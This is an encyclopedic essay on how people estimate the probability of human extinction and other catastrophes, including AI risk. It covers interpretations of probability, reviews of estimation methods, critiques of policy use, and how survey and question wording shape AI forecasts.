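# Reasoning about humanity's long-run future: probability, forecasting and the study of method

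## What the subject is and the ideas it uses

Reasoning about humanity's long-run future means judging the probability of very large events that have few or no precedents, such as human extinction or the arrival of a technology that transforms society. The subject draws on probability theory, philosophy, risk analysis and the study of forecasting. Much of it concerns method, specifically how anyone can estimate the probability of something that has never happened and how others can tell whether to trust the estimate.

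A typical question is how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. In July 2008, participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks wrote down their best guesses, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero, and they thought cognitive biases had probably affected the other replies.

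An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. The same method would put the chance of human extinction at 0% however great the danger had been, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Researchers can instead count similar events, such as extinctions of animal species or collapses of empires, but they then have to argue that humanity in this century is enough like those species or empires. For some hazards, even this comparison is hard to justify. In the 2008 survey, the two hazards with the highest median extinction estimates, at 5% each, were weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (machinery assembled at the scale of molecules) and superintelligent AI, neither of which existed at the time.

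### How the subject took shape

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a class of dangers that threaten humankind as a whole and noted how little systematic work anyone had done on them. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with three years of funding, and it stayed open until 16 April 2024. Its fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

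The institute spent much of its first few years on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, it gradually settled on three main interests: enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition; global catastrophic and existential risk; and methodology, or "how to think well about these highly uncertain things".

Part of the work on method concerned observation selection effects, distortions that arise because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Bostrom had already been studying these effects, and he and his colleagues applied the idea to extinction risk and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In forecasting, the economist Robin Hanson, a research associate, was an early advocate of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as a rough probability. Jason Matheny, a former member,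 started forecasting tournaments that led to "superforecasting", the practice of relying on people with strong records on short-range questions.

Another strand of research, which Sandberg calls reasoning under extreme uncertainty, covered how to estimate the probability of unprecedented events, or the time until they happen, and how to judge whether work on a problem of unknown difficulty is worth the effort. This mattered to the institute in practice because it had to choose its own research topics. The work also had uses outside the institute. The reinsurance company Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models, and its collaboration with the institute produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015.

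Some of the discussion took place outside the journals. In November 2006 the institute helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the study of the future. It later became Hanson's personal blog, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) gathered 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The methods behind these claims ranged from philosophical argument and opinion polls to models of physical and social systems.

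### Probability as frequency and as credence

A probability such as 19% can be understood as a frequency. The probability of heads is then the number of heads in a suitable run of tosses divided by the number of tosses. This interpretation makes probabilities easy to check and suits insurance and public health well, but it works poorly for events that happen only once. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, which has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1 however fair it is, and notes that a coin never tossed has no frequency at all.

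Some frequentists reply that a probability is the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on forever. We can more or less imagine this for a coin, but for extinction by 2100 we would have to imagine an endless series of twenty-first centuries, and it is hard to see what would determine how they turned out. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that single cases have no probability. He held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, and by the same standard the question of how probable extinction is by 2100 has no answer.

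The other understanding treats a probability as a credence, or degree of belief. The traditional way to measure a credence is by betting. A person has a credence of 19% in an event if they would either buy or sell, for 19 pence, a bet that pays £1 if the event occurs. A bet on the end of the world is impractical because the winner could not collect. For this and other reasons, some philosophers ask only what price a person would consider fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

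Credences are personal but still subject to rules. Suppose someone gives 5% to extinction through war and 4% to extinction through disease, and believes that both cannot happen, yet gives only 7% to extinction through one or the other. A bookmaker can sell this person the two separate £1 bets for 9 pence in total and buy the combined £1 bet from them for 7 pence. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bookmaker keeps 2 pence. Many philosophers conclude that rational credences must obey the ordinary laws of probability, though the argument has its critics.

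Reasoning about the long-run future requires credences because people have to act before there are any frequencies to go by. Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so in that sense there was no objective danger. But the people who had to decide didn't know this and could only go by how likely the disaster seemed on the evidence they had. Bostrom argues that every such decision rests on subjective probability of this kind.

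The obvious objection to credences is that a person can choose any number. The strictest subjectivists do allow this, so long as the person's credences are consistent with each other and respond properly to evidence, so they permit some wild opinions. Beard and colleagues point to a practical safeguard. Anyone who states a credence has to give reasons for it, and others can then dispute those reasons or add their own evidence.

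### Bayes' rule

The usual standard for responding to evidence is Bayes' rule. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. A person starts with a prior, the credence held before taking E into account. On learning E, that person should move to the credence that they previously held in H on the supposition that E is true. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

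odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H. If the prior is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence that is five times as likely if H is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by 5, giving 5 to 99. The corresponding probability is 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

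The evidence raises the probability of H only from 1% to about 5%, a smaller jump than people often expect, and counting cases shows why. Suppose H is true in 10 of 1,000 situations and false in 990. If the evidence appears in half of the true cases and a tenth of the false ones, which keeps the ratio at five, it appears in 5 true cases and 99 false ones. The false cases still far outnumber the true ones because there were so many more of them to begin with.

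The result depends heavily on the prior. With the same evidence, a prior of 10% rises to about 36%, while a prior of 0.1% rises only to about 0.5%. Further evidence brings people with different priors closer together. After four independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of five, someone who began at 1% reaches about 86%, and someone who began at 10% reaches nearly 99%. Most sciences keep gathering evidence, so a poor prior has little lasting effect. Beard and colleagues observe that evidence about existential risk is sparse, which gives the prior disproportionate weight.

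### Existential risk, global catastrophe and the past cases

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from Bostrom, whose wording was slightly wider and covered any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster that left survivors with no prospect of recovery would therefore qualify. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds a qualification in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become uninhabitable, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. This is why the question about 2100 includes a date.

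A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale that need not end humanity. The Oxford Martin School's page on *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, mentions wars and plagues as examples that have already occurred. Estimates of a risk can depend heavily on how severe a disaster must be to count. In the 2008 survey, the median estimate of the chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100 was 60%. The median was 5% for a billion deaths and 0.05% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, the medians for the same three outcomes were 10%, 5% and 5%. Saying that pandemics are more or less dangerous than AI therefore means very little unless the speaker specifies how severe a disaster they have in mind.

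A reference class is the set of past cases that a new case is counted among, and a base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in that class. If 3 of 100 comparable dams have failed, the base rate of failure is 3%. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with his own chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class. The vowels are clearly irrelevant, but choosing between "male" and "male non-smoker" takes some judgment about causes, and the choice is much harder for humanity as a whole.

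Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty should occur. A single forecast about 2100 cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Researchers can test the same forecaster on many short-range questions, using scoring formulas that reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It takes a further argument to show that a good record on those questions supports trusting the forecaster about the distant future.

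### Risk and deep uncertainty

The fate of civilisation seems to be uncertain in a different way from a coin toss. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is so unusual that "it is impossible to form a group of instances". Extinction is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, though the phrase "existential risk" uses "risk" in its everyday sense of a possible harm.

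A newer term for the harder condition is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. RAND's analysts favour policies that hold up across many plausible futures over those that are best for one predicted future. Robert Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) argues that under these conditions, methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

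Beard and colleagues think people can't avoid putting numbers on the risk of extinction, because they must decide which dangers to work on first and must sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. That seems right. A government that funds pandemic vaccines ahead of asteroid detection has compared the two dangers, even if no official wrote the comparison down. But a figure can be good enough to rank two hazards and still be far too uncertain to support a policy that depends on its exact value. One way to show how uncertain it is is to give a range of probabilities, known as imprecise probability.

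Knight allowed more use of numerical probabilities than his distinction suggests. He wrote that when only a single case is at stake, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they express their opinion as a probability and treat it like any other. He also noticed that a person's judgments can be grouped even when the events cannot, and that errors across such a group tend to cancel out to some extent. Calibration tests use much the same idea.

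### Why these questions are hard

Four features set questions like the one about 2100 apart from ordinary forecasting.

- Human extinction has no precedent, so there is no record of past cases from which to take a frequency.
- Forecasters get little feedback, because answers about distant dates come due too late to learn from and an existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's words, leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors".
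- All the evidence comes from survivors, since a history that had ended in extinction would have left nobody to study it.
- Forecasts can change behaviour: people who come to take a danger more seriously may work harder to prevent it, and a high estimate may then help to make itself wrong.

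## Why the methods need study of their own

Sensible methods often give very different answers, which makes the lack of precedents and feedback a more serious problem. This is one reason to study the methods themselves alongside particular dangers such as pandemics or nuclear war. Three other arguments support doing so, and each has its limits.

### The case for studying method

People can reach very different figures from the same evidence because they process it differently. Suppose two models of some danger seem equally credible, and one gives a probability of 10% and the other 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, while the contest's own error bars ran from 7% to 35%. Readers argued in the comments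 over whether the right choice was a geometric mean of probabilities, a geometric mean of odds or a simple average.

The problem remains even when historical data are available. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. They also quote a researcher who compared his estimate for extreme solar storms with a colleague's and could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". But a wide gap can come from the inputs rather than the choice of method. Both pandemic estimates used the same simple model, so their inputs must have differed, and settling which inputs are right takes knowledge of laboratories.

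Another argument is that, with so little feedback, errors go uncorrected, so bad figures can stay in use. According to Beard and colleagues, existential risk researchers widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

People who study methods for forecasting human extinction cannot check them against actual extinctions. They can look for faults such as a misread source or a missing range of uncertainty, and they can try a method on questions that do get answered. These checks can show that a method is bad more easily than they can show that it is good.

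A single overlooked point can also reverse a conclusion. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls an idea or argument a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could improve medicine and supply clean energy, which favours funding it, but it could also give terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. If the technology is possible, though, somebody will almost certainly develop it, and it would be better if the developers were responsible people, which favours funding again. But if responsible people are already ahead, extra money only leaves them less time to prepare for the dangers.

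Further considerations keep reversing the conclusion. Perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large nanotechnology project is under way. A project that starts earlier, with less knowledge to build on, will take longer to finish and so leave more time to prepare, which argues for starting at once. But superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would do little about the danger from AI, which argues for delay. Yet open opposition would antagonise the scientists involved, so it may be wiser to work with them and press for safeguards. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and he sees no clear reason to think that this one has ended.

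The example is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice and look for missed considerations before doing anything irreversible, but a weaker reason to expect that looking will settle the matter. If every new argument reverses the previous conclusion, the conclusion someone stops at deserves little confidence, because the next argument may reverse it too. Bostrom suggests changing one's estimate of a plan's value by less than a new argument seems to require. He also thinks the problem mainly affects people who try to do the most good across the whole future, since people trying to live an ordinary good life can learn from the billions who have already tried.

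The remaining argument is that better methods for ranking projects matter more when the projects differ widely in value. Suppose a foundation must choose one of ten projects, and one of them does 100 units of good while the others do 1 unit each. Choosing at random yields 10.9 units on average. A method that raises the chance of picking the best project from 10% to 20% raises that average to 20.8 units, nearly twice as much. If the ten projects ranged evenly from 9 to 11 units, even a perfect ranking would yield only a tenth more than choosing at random.

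Better ranking is therefore worthwhile if options differ greatly in value, but the evidence that they do often comes from the methods being studied. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites estimates of how many beings the future could hold, ranging from 10^16 if humanity stays on Earth to 10^58 happy simulations if it spreads through space. If the higher figure is right, a project that slightly reduces the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else. The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, an interview with the philosopher David Thorstad, raises the option of using conventional demographic projections instead, which would make the project's advantage much smaller.

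### What reviews of the methods found

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, observed that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods by criteria such as effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other contexts. The simplest is to ask people for a number. In another, the assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judges each one. In "evidential reasoning", the assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction. The two figures need not add up to 100%, so the result is an imprecise probability. In a scenario method, the assessor imagines ways humanity could die out until few new ones come to mind, then judges what share of all possible futures they represent.

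Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods and having a panel of experts consider all the results before giving an overall judgment. Beard and colleagues fear that this would blend perspectives that are valuable because they differ, and that the extra work would discourage researchers. They prefer to choose a method that suits the purpose and the resources available.

Their own review, which covered the 67 probability claims and 13 kinds of hazard, rated ten methods from "very low" to "high" on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it lets researchers express doubt and counter bias), accessibility (whether a small research group could carry it out) and utility (whether the results would help policymakers).

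| Method | What researchers do | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project from past events with a simple formula | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
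| Bayesian networks | Map how causes affect each other's probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Extend existing models, for example of climate | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Give a personal judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many judgments | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Give some people's judgments more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
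| Structured expert elicitation | Train or question experts, or let them revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on outcomes | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments. The ratings are informal judgments, and the reviewers were less sure of some than of others.

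More troublingly, Beard and colleagues found that researchers on existential risk repeated poor and even discredited estimates, in academic papers as well as in public, although better ones existed. Many authors had not explained their reasoning or stated how uncertain they were, even where this would have taken little effort. The reviewers attributed this mainly to concern for reputation, because admitting doubt may make an author seem less credible and showing the reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes. One author openly selected his evidence on nuclear war to avoid seeming "alarmist". The reviewers pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a better model, because it uses one set of terms for how probable an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding.

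Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors:

probability of existential catastrophe from an event = probability of the event × probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to count

If the chance of a nuclear war were 10%, and the chance that such a war would destroy civilisation were 5%, the chance of nuclear war destroying civilisation would be 0.5%. Estimating the second probability requires research on how survivors would cope. Beard and colleagues set their threshold for existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they collected did not estimate the chance of such a collapse. According to Baum, those studies do not give the probability of an existential catastrophe.

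Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use, as the table shows. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but thought researchers could easily improve both the results and the ease of use. Their original review partly supports them. It cites evidence that a few hours of training teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of the people who published personal estimates reported having had any. Training would help with the careless estimates, but it would not make a good model of a global disaster easy to build.

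Baum's last point limits the case for quantifying risks. A probability matters only if it could change a decision, and an action that reduces a risk without any drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But most actions have drawbacks, and choosing between two with large drawbacks requires some idea of how large the risks are.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

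In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments' use of AI extinction estimates, though not to forecasting as an academic activity or to its use by companies. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic, and argue that all of them fail.

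- **Induction from past cases.** There is no suitable reference class. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Deduction from a theory.** This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and physics indicates how large an impact would be catastrophic. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
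- **Subjective judgment.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster about AI, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over and ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Being 95% sure that F would outscore G would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring formula and around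 a trillion under another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates of extinction risk from AI to err on the high side. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring formula imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high. If policymakers multiply even a 1% risk by billions of lives, drastic measures will seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

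Much of this is persuasive, especially the point that a number has no authority without the reasoning behind it. The argument about scores is weaker than it looks, because it depends on giving F and G different questions, few of them about rare events. Suppose both answer the same thousand questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. G's answers imply ten events, but only about five will happen, so F will usually score better. Testers can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still have to show that someone who doesn't exaggerate the risk of ordinary rare events also doesn't exaggerate the risk of extinction.

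The most common reply is that a decision made without an explicit estimate still implies one. If a safety measure costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance of needing it were below 1 in 1,000. A reader commenting on the essay makes the related point that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

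This reply shows that a government cannot avoid the question by ignoring the forecasts. But the unstated estimate is usually only a limit, such as "below 1 in 1,000", and stating a number does not make it accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and a better forecast would not refute it.

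A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus gives a different defence in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that stated probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so this defence doesn't address the disputed cases.

### Whose values and whose judgment

Cremer and Kemp, who were then working at research institutes for existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that the field's dominant approach builds moral views into what looks like measurement. Anyone who counts the loss of humanity's "potential" as an existential catastrophe needs some idea of which futures are worth having. Bostrom's fuller account ties that potential to reaching a very high level of technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe,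 which many people would find strange. Cremer and Kemp say that more neutral wording only hides the choice of values and leaves it unclear how much potential humanity must lose, or how permanently, for the loss to count as a catastrophe.

Values can affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they propose. Cremer and Kemp complain that well-known books list hazards but neglect what makes societies vulnerable to them. A moderate volcanic eruption might do catastrophic damage if it hit critical infrastructure, but a search for a single event that could kill everybody would miss it. They also think that writers on existential risk are too quick to dismiss halting a dangerous technology, partly because those writers regard technological progress as inevitable or necessary.

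The field is also narrow. Most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very wealthy donors pay for much of it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the ethics of extinction and of different futures, and to bring in people with other backgrounds and beliefs. They also want citizens' assemblies to consider the policies that researchers propose.

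Cremer and Kemp's objection is strongest against probabilities of existential catastrophe in the broad sense, because two people can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. It is weaker against a probability of extinction, since whether anyone is alive in 2100 does not depend on which futures are desirable. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that scientists can study this question separately.

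Cremer and Kemp's case for diversity relies partly on models in which varied groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. These models make it plausible that a narrow field has blind spots, but they don't show that a wider group would estimate extinction risk well. Citizens' assemblies have a stronger claim to decide which risks are acceptable than to estimate them, because the public will bear those risks. The methods still need study, and Cremer and Kemp call for the field to agree on a trustworthy methodology.

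### Whether method can advance on its own

A more practical objection, which history partly supports, is that people improve methods only by working on particular risks. Engineers developed fault trees to analyse safety failures, and the Future of Humanity Institute, in Sandberg's account, invented conceptual tools as it needed them to start work on neglected topics. In their review, Beard and colleagues gave the highest scores to large models adapted from fields such as climate science, and specialists outside existential risk research made the most thorough of these adaptations. Someone who studied only probability theory would be unlikely to produce such an adaptation.

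But specialists may not know which methods other fields use. Beard and colleagues found that the choice of method seemed to depend heavily on the hazard, although most methods could be used much more widely. Fault trees did spread from engineering to the study of nuclear war and AI safety. Bayesian networks handle connected causes better than fault trees do, but by 2020 they had been applied to catastrophic flooding and not directly to existential risk. The objection is right about where new methods usually come from, but comparing methods and carrying them between fields is separate work that a specialist in one hazard has little reason to do.

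## Turning a large question into one that can be answered

Before anyone can estimate the chance that AI will be a catastrophe, someone has to decide what would count as a catastrophe. Forecasters therefore prefer resolvable questions, which are worded so that a later observer can settle them without dispute. Turning "Will AI be a catastrophe?" into a resolvable question takes several choices, and nearly all of them leave out part of what the asker wanted to know.

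### Rewriting the question step by step

"Catastrophe" could cover mass death, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or a gradual loss of human control. Mass death is the easiest of these to measure, so the question could become "Will AI kill a very large number of people?" Observers would then know what to look for, but the answer would be no even if AI led to a lasting tyranny that killed few people. Including tyranny would make the question vague again. The forecaster Sempere finds in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that phrases such as "disempowering humanity" stay ambiguous even when forecasters spread them over several questions.

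A forecasting question has to replace "very large" with a number, such as one million deaths in a year. People can check whether the total passed that threshold, and someone will probably be alive to do so. But the question then treats 999,999 deaths the same as none, and extinction the same as 1,000,001 deaths. Extinction needs a threshold too. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the one from the XPT, which treated humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were alive. A few thousand survivors might rebuild, so this rule could count some recoverable disasters as extinction.

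The cause is harder to define. A terrorist might design a virus with an AI system's help, or a general might launch missiles after a false alarm from one. Under the XPT's rule, an extinction counts as caused by AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. That rule could cover both cases. Someone worried mainly about AI systems acting against everyone's wishes might count only deaths that no human intended, which makes the question more precise but excludes the terrorist's attack. Either rule is hard to apply when causes combine. GCRI, Baum's institute, points out that several events together can cause harm above a threshold that none would reach alone.

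If a question about a future disaster has no deadline, a forecaster who answers yes can never be proved wrong. A deadline of 2050 fixes that and lets some of today's forecasters learn how they did, but the answer would be no even if the disaster happened in 2051.

Someone must then judge the outcome. A panel appointed later can weigh disputed evidence, but forecasters are then predicting what the panel will conclude, which may differ from what happened. If humanity went extinct, there would be no panel, and rewards for accuracy stop working well short of extinction. Sempere's example is a prize for correctly predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. The prize would be worth little to anyone who correctly answered yes, so forecasters have a reason to answer no.

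The remaining choice concerns policy. If the question leaves it out, a low estimate could mean that AI is fairly safe or that governments will act in time. Asking for the probability "if no measures are taken" looks like the solution, but Sempere notes that nobody could resolve such a question once people had responded to the danger. A narrower condition can be checked, at the cost of covering only one policy. The finished question might read:

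> Suppose no international treaty limiting the training of AI systems is in force on 1 January 2035. Will AI systems cause more than one million deaths that no human intended, within any twelve months between that date and 1 January 2050? A five-person panel appointed by the World Health Organization will decide by majority whether this has happened.

A forecaster can be right or wrong about this, but an answer of 2% reveals almost nothing about their views on dictatorship, terrorism or the year 2060.

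One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. Sempere credits this approach to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. It suits a concept like human-level AI, which has at least five definitions according to Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin. But it creates more work, and forecasters get bored answering near-identical questions.

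### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in wording can shift the answers to a question by decades, even when the question seems clear. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one in early 2026. The years researchers predicted are an old guide to what they expect now, but the comparison between wordings is still useful.

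AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation.

| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet the two 50% dates are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. AI Impacts can't have meant respondents to include that time, because it told them in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have ignored the instruction.

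Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in how the questions were set up. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who were asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

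In another experiment, AI Impacts kept the event the same and randomly assigned respondents one of two answer formats. Half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until the event reached each one. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Because the formats were assigned at random, differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

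Some changes of wording matter less. Different respondents were given different versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and one version covered only the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%, according to Grace's *FAQ*.

A single median year therefore leaves out a lot of information. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations and suggests reporting a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either median alone, but we cannot tell from the pooled figures which wording came closer to what the researchers believed.

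### A prediction about votes, misread as a probability

Readers can also mistake what forecasters were asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of forecasts about AI. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

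Reality might match some of these details and miss others, which makes the scenario hard to resolve. The institute therefore asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the closest to reality in a December 2030 vote. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

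A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose Ana is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most will choose the moderate one. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but Ana thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote, while Ben thinks it has a 23% chance. The original report also omitted the word "closest", although a future can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others without including everything that scenario describes.

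A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, raised both problems in November 2025. Another writer, titotal, took up the voting problem with the institute and published a full explanation. The institute corrected its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not recover the experts' own probabilities, because nobody had asked for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later round, from April and May 2026, in which LEAP asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario might arrive.

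### Conditional forecasts

The treaty clause in the finished question about AI deaths makes the answer a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

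Conditional forecasts have to fit together. If U is the outcome and C is the condition, then:

probability of U = (probability of C × probability of U if C) + (probability of not-C × probability of U if not-C)

Someone who gives U a probability of 8% overall, and 18% if C occurs, cannot consistently think C is more than about 44% likely, because 44% of 18% is already 8%. McCaslin and colleagues built a similar check into their survey and asked participants to revise answers that failed it.

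Their study used conditional forecasts to look for early signs of a distant danger. In the method, called conditional trees, a person first estimates the answer to an "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The person then names earlier events that would change the estimate, and the tree branches on whether each one happens.

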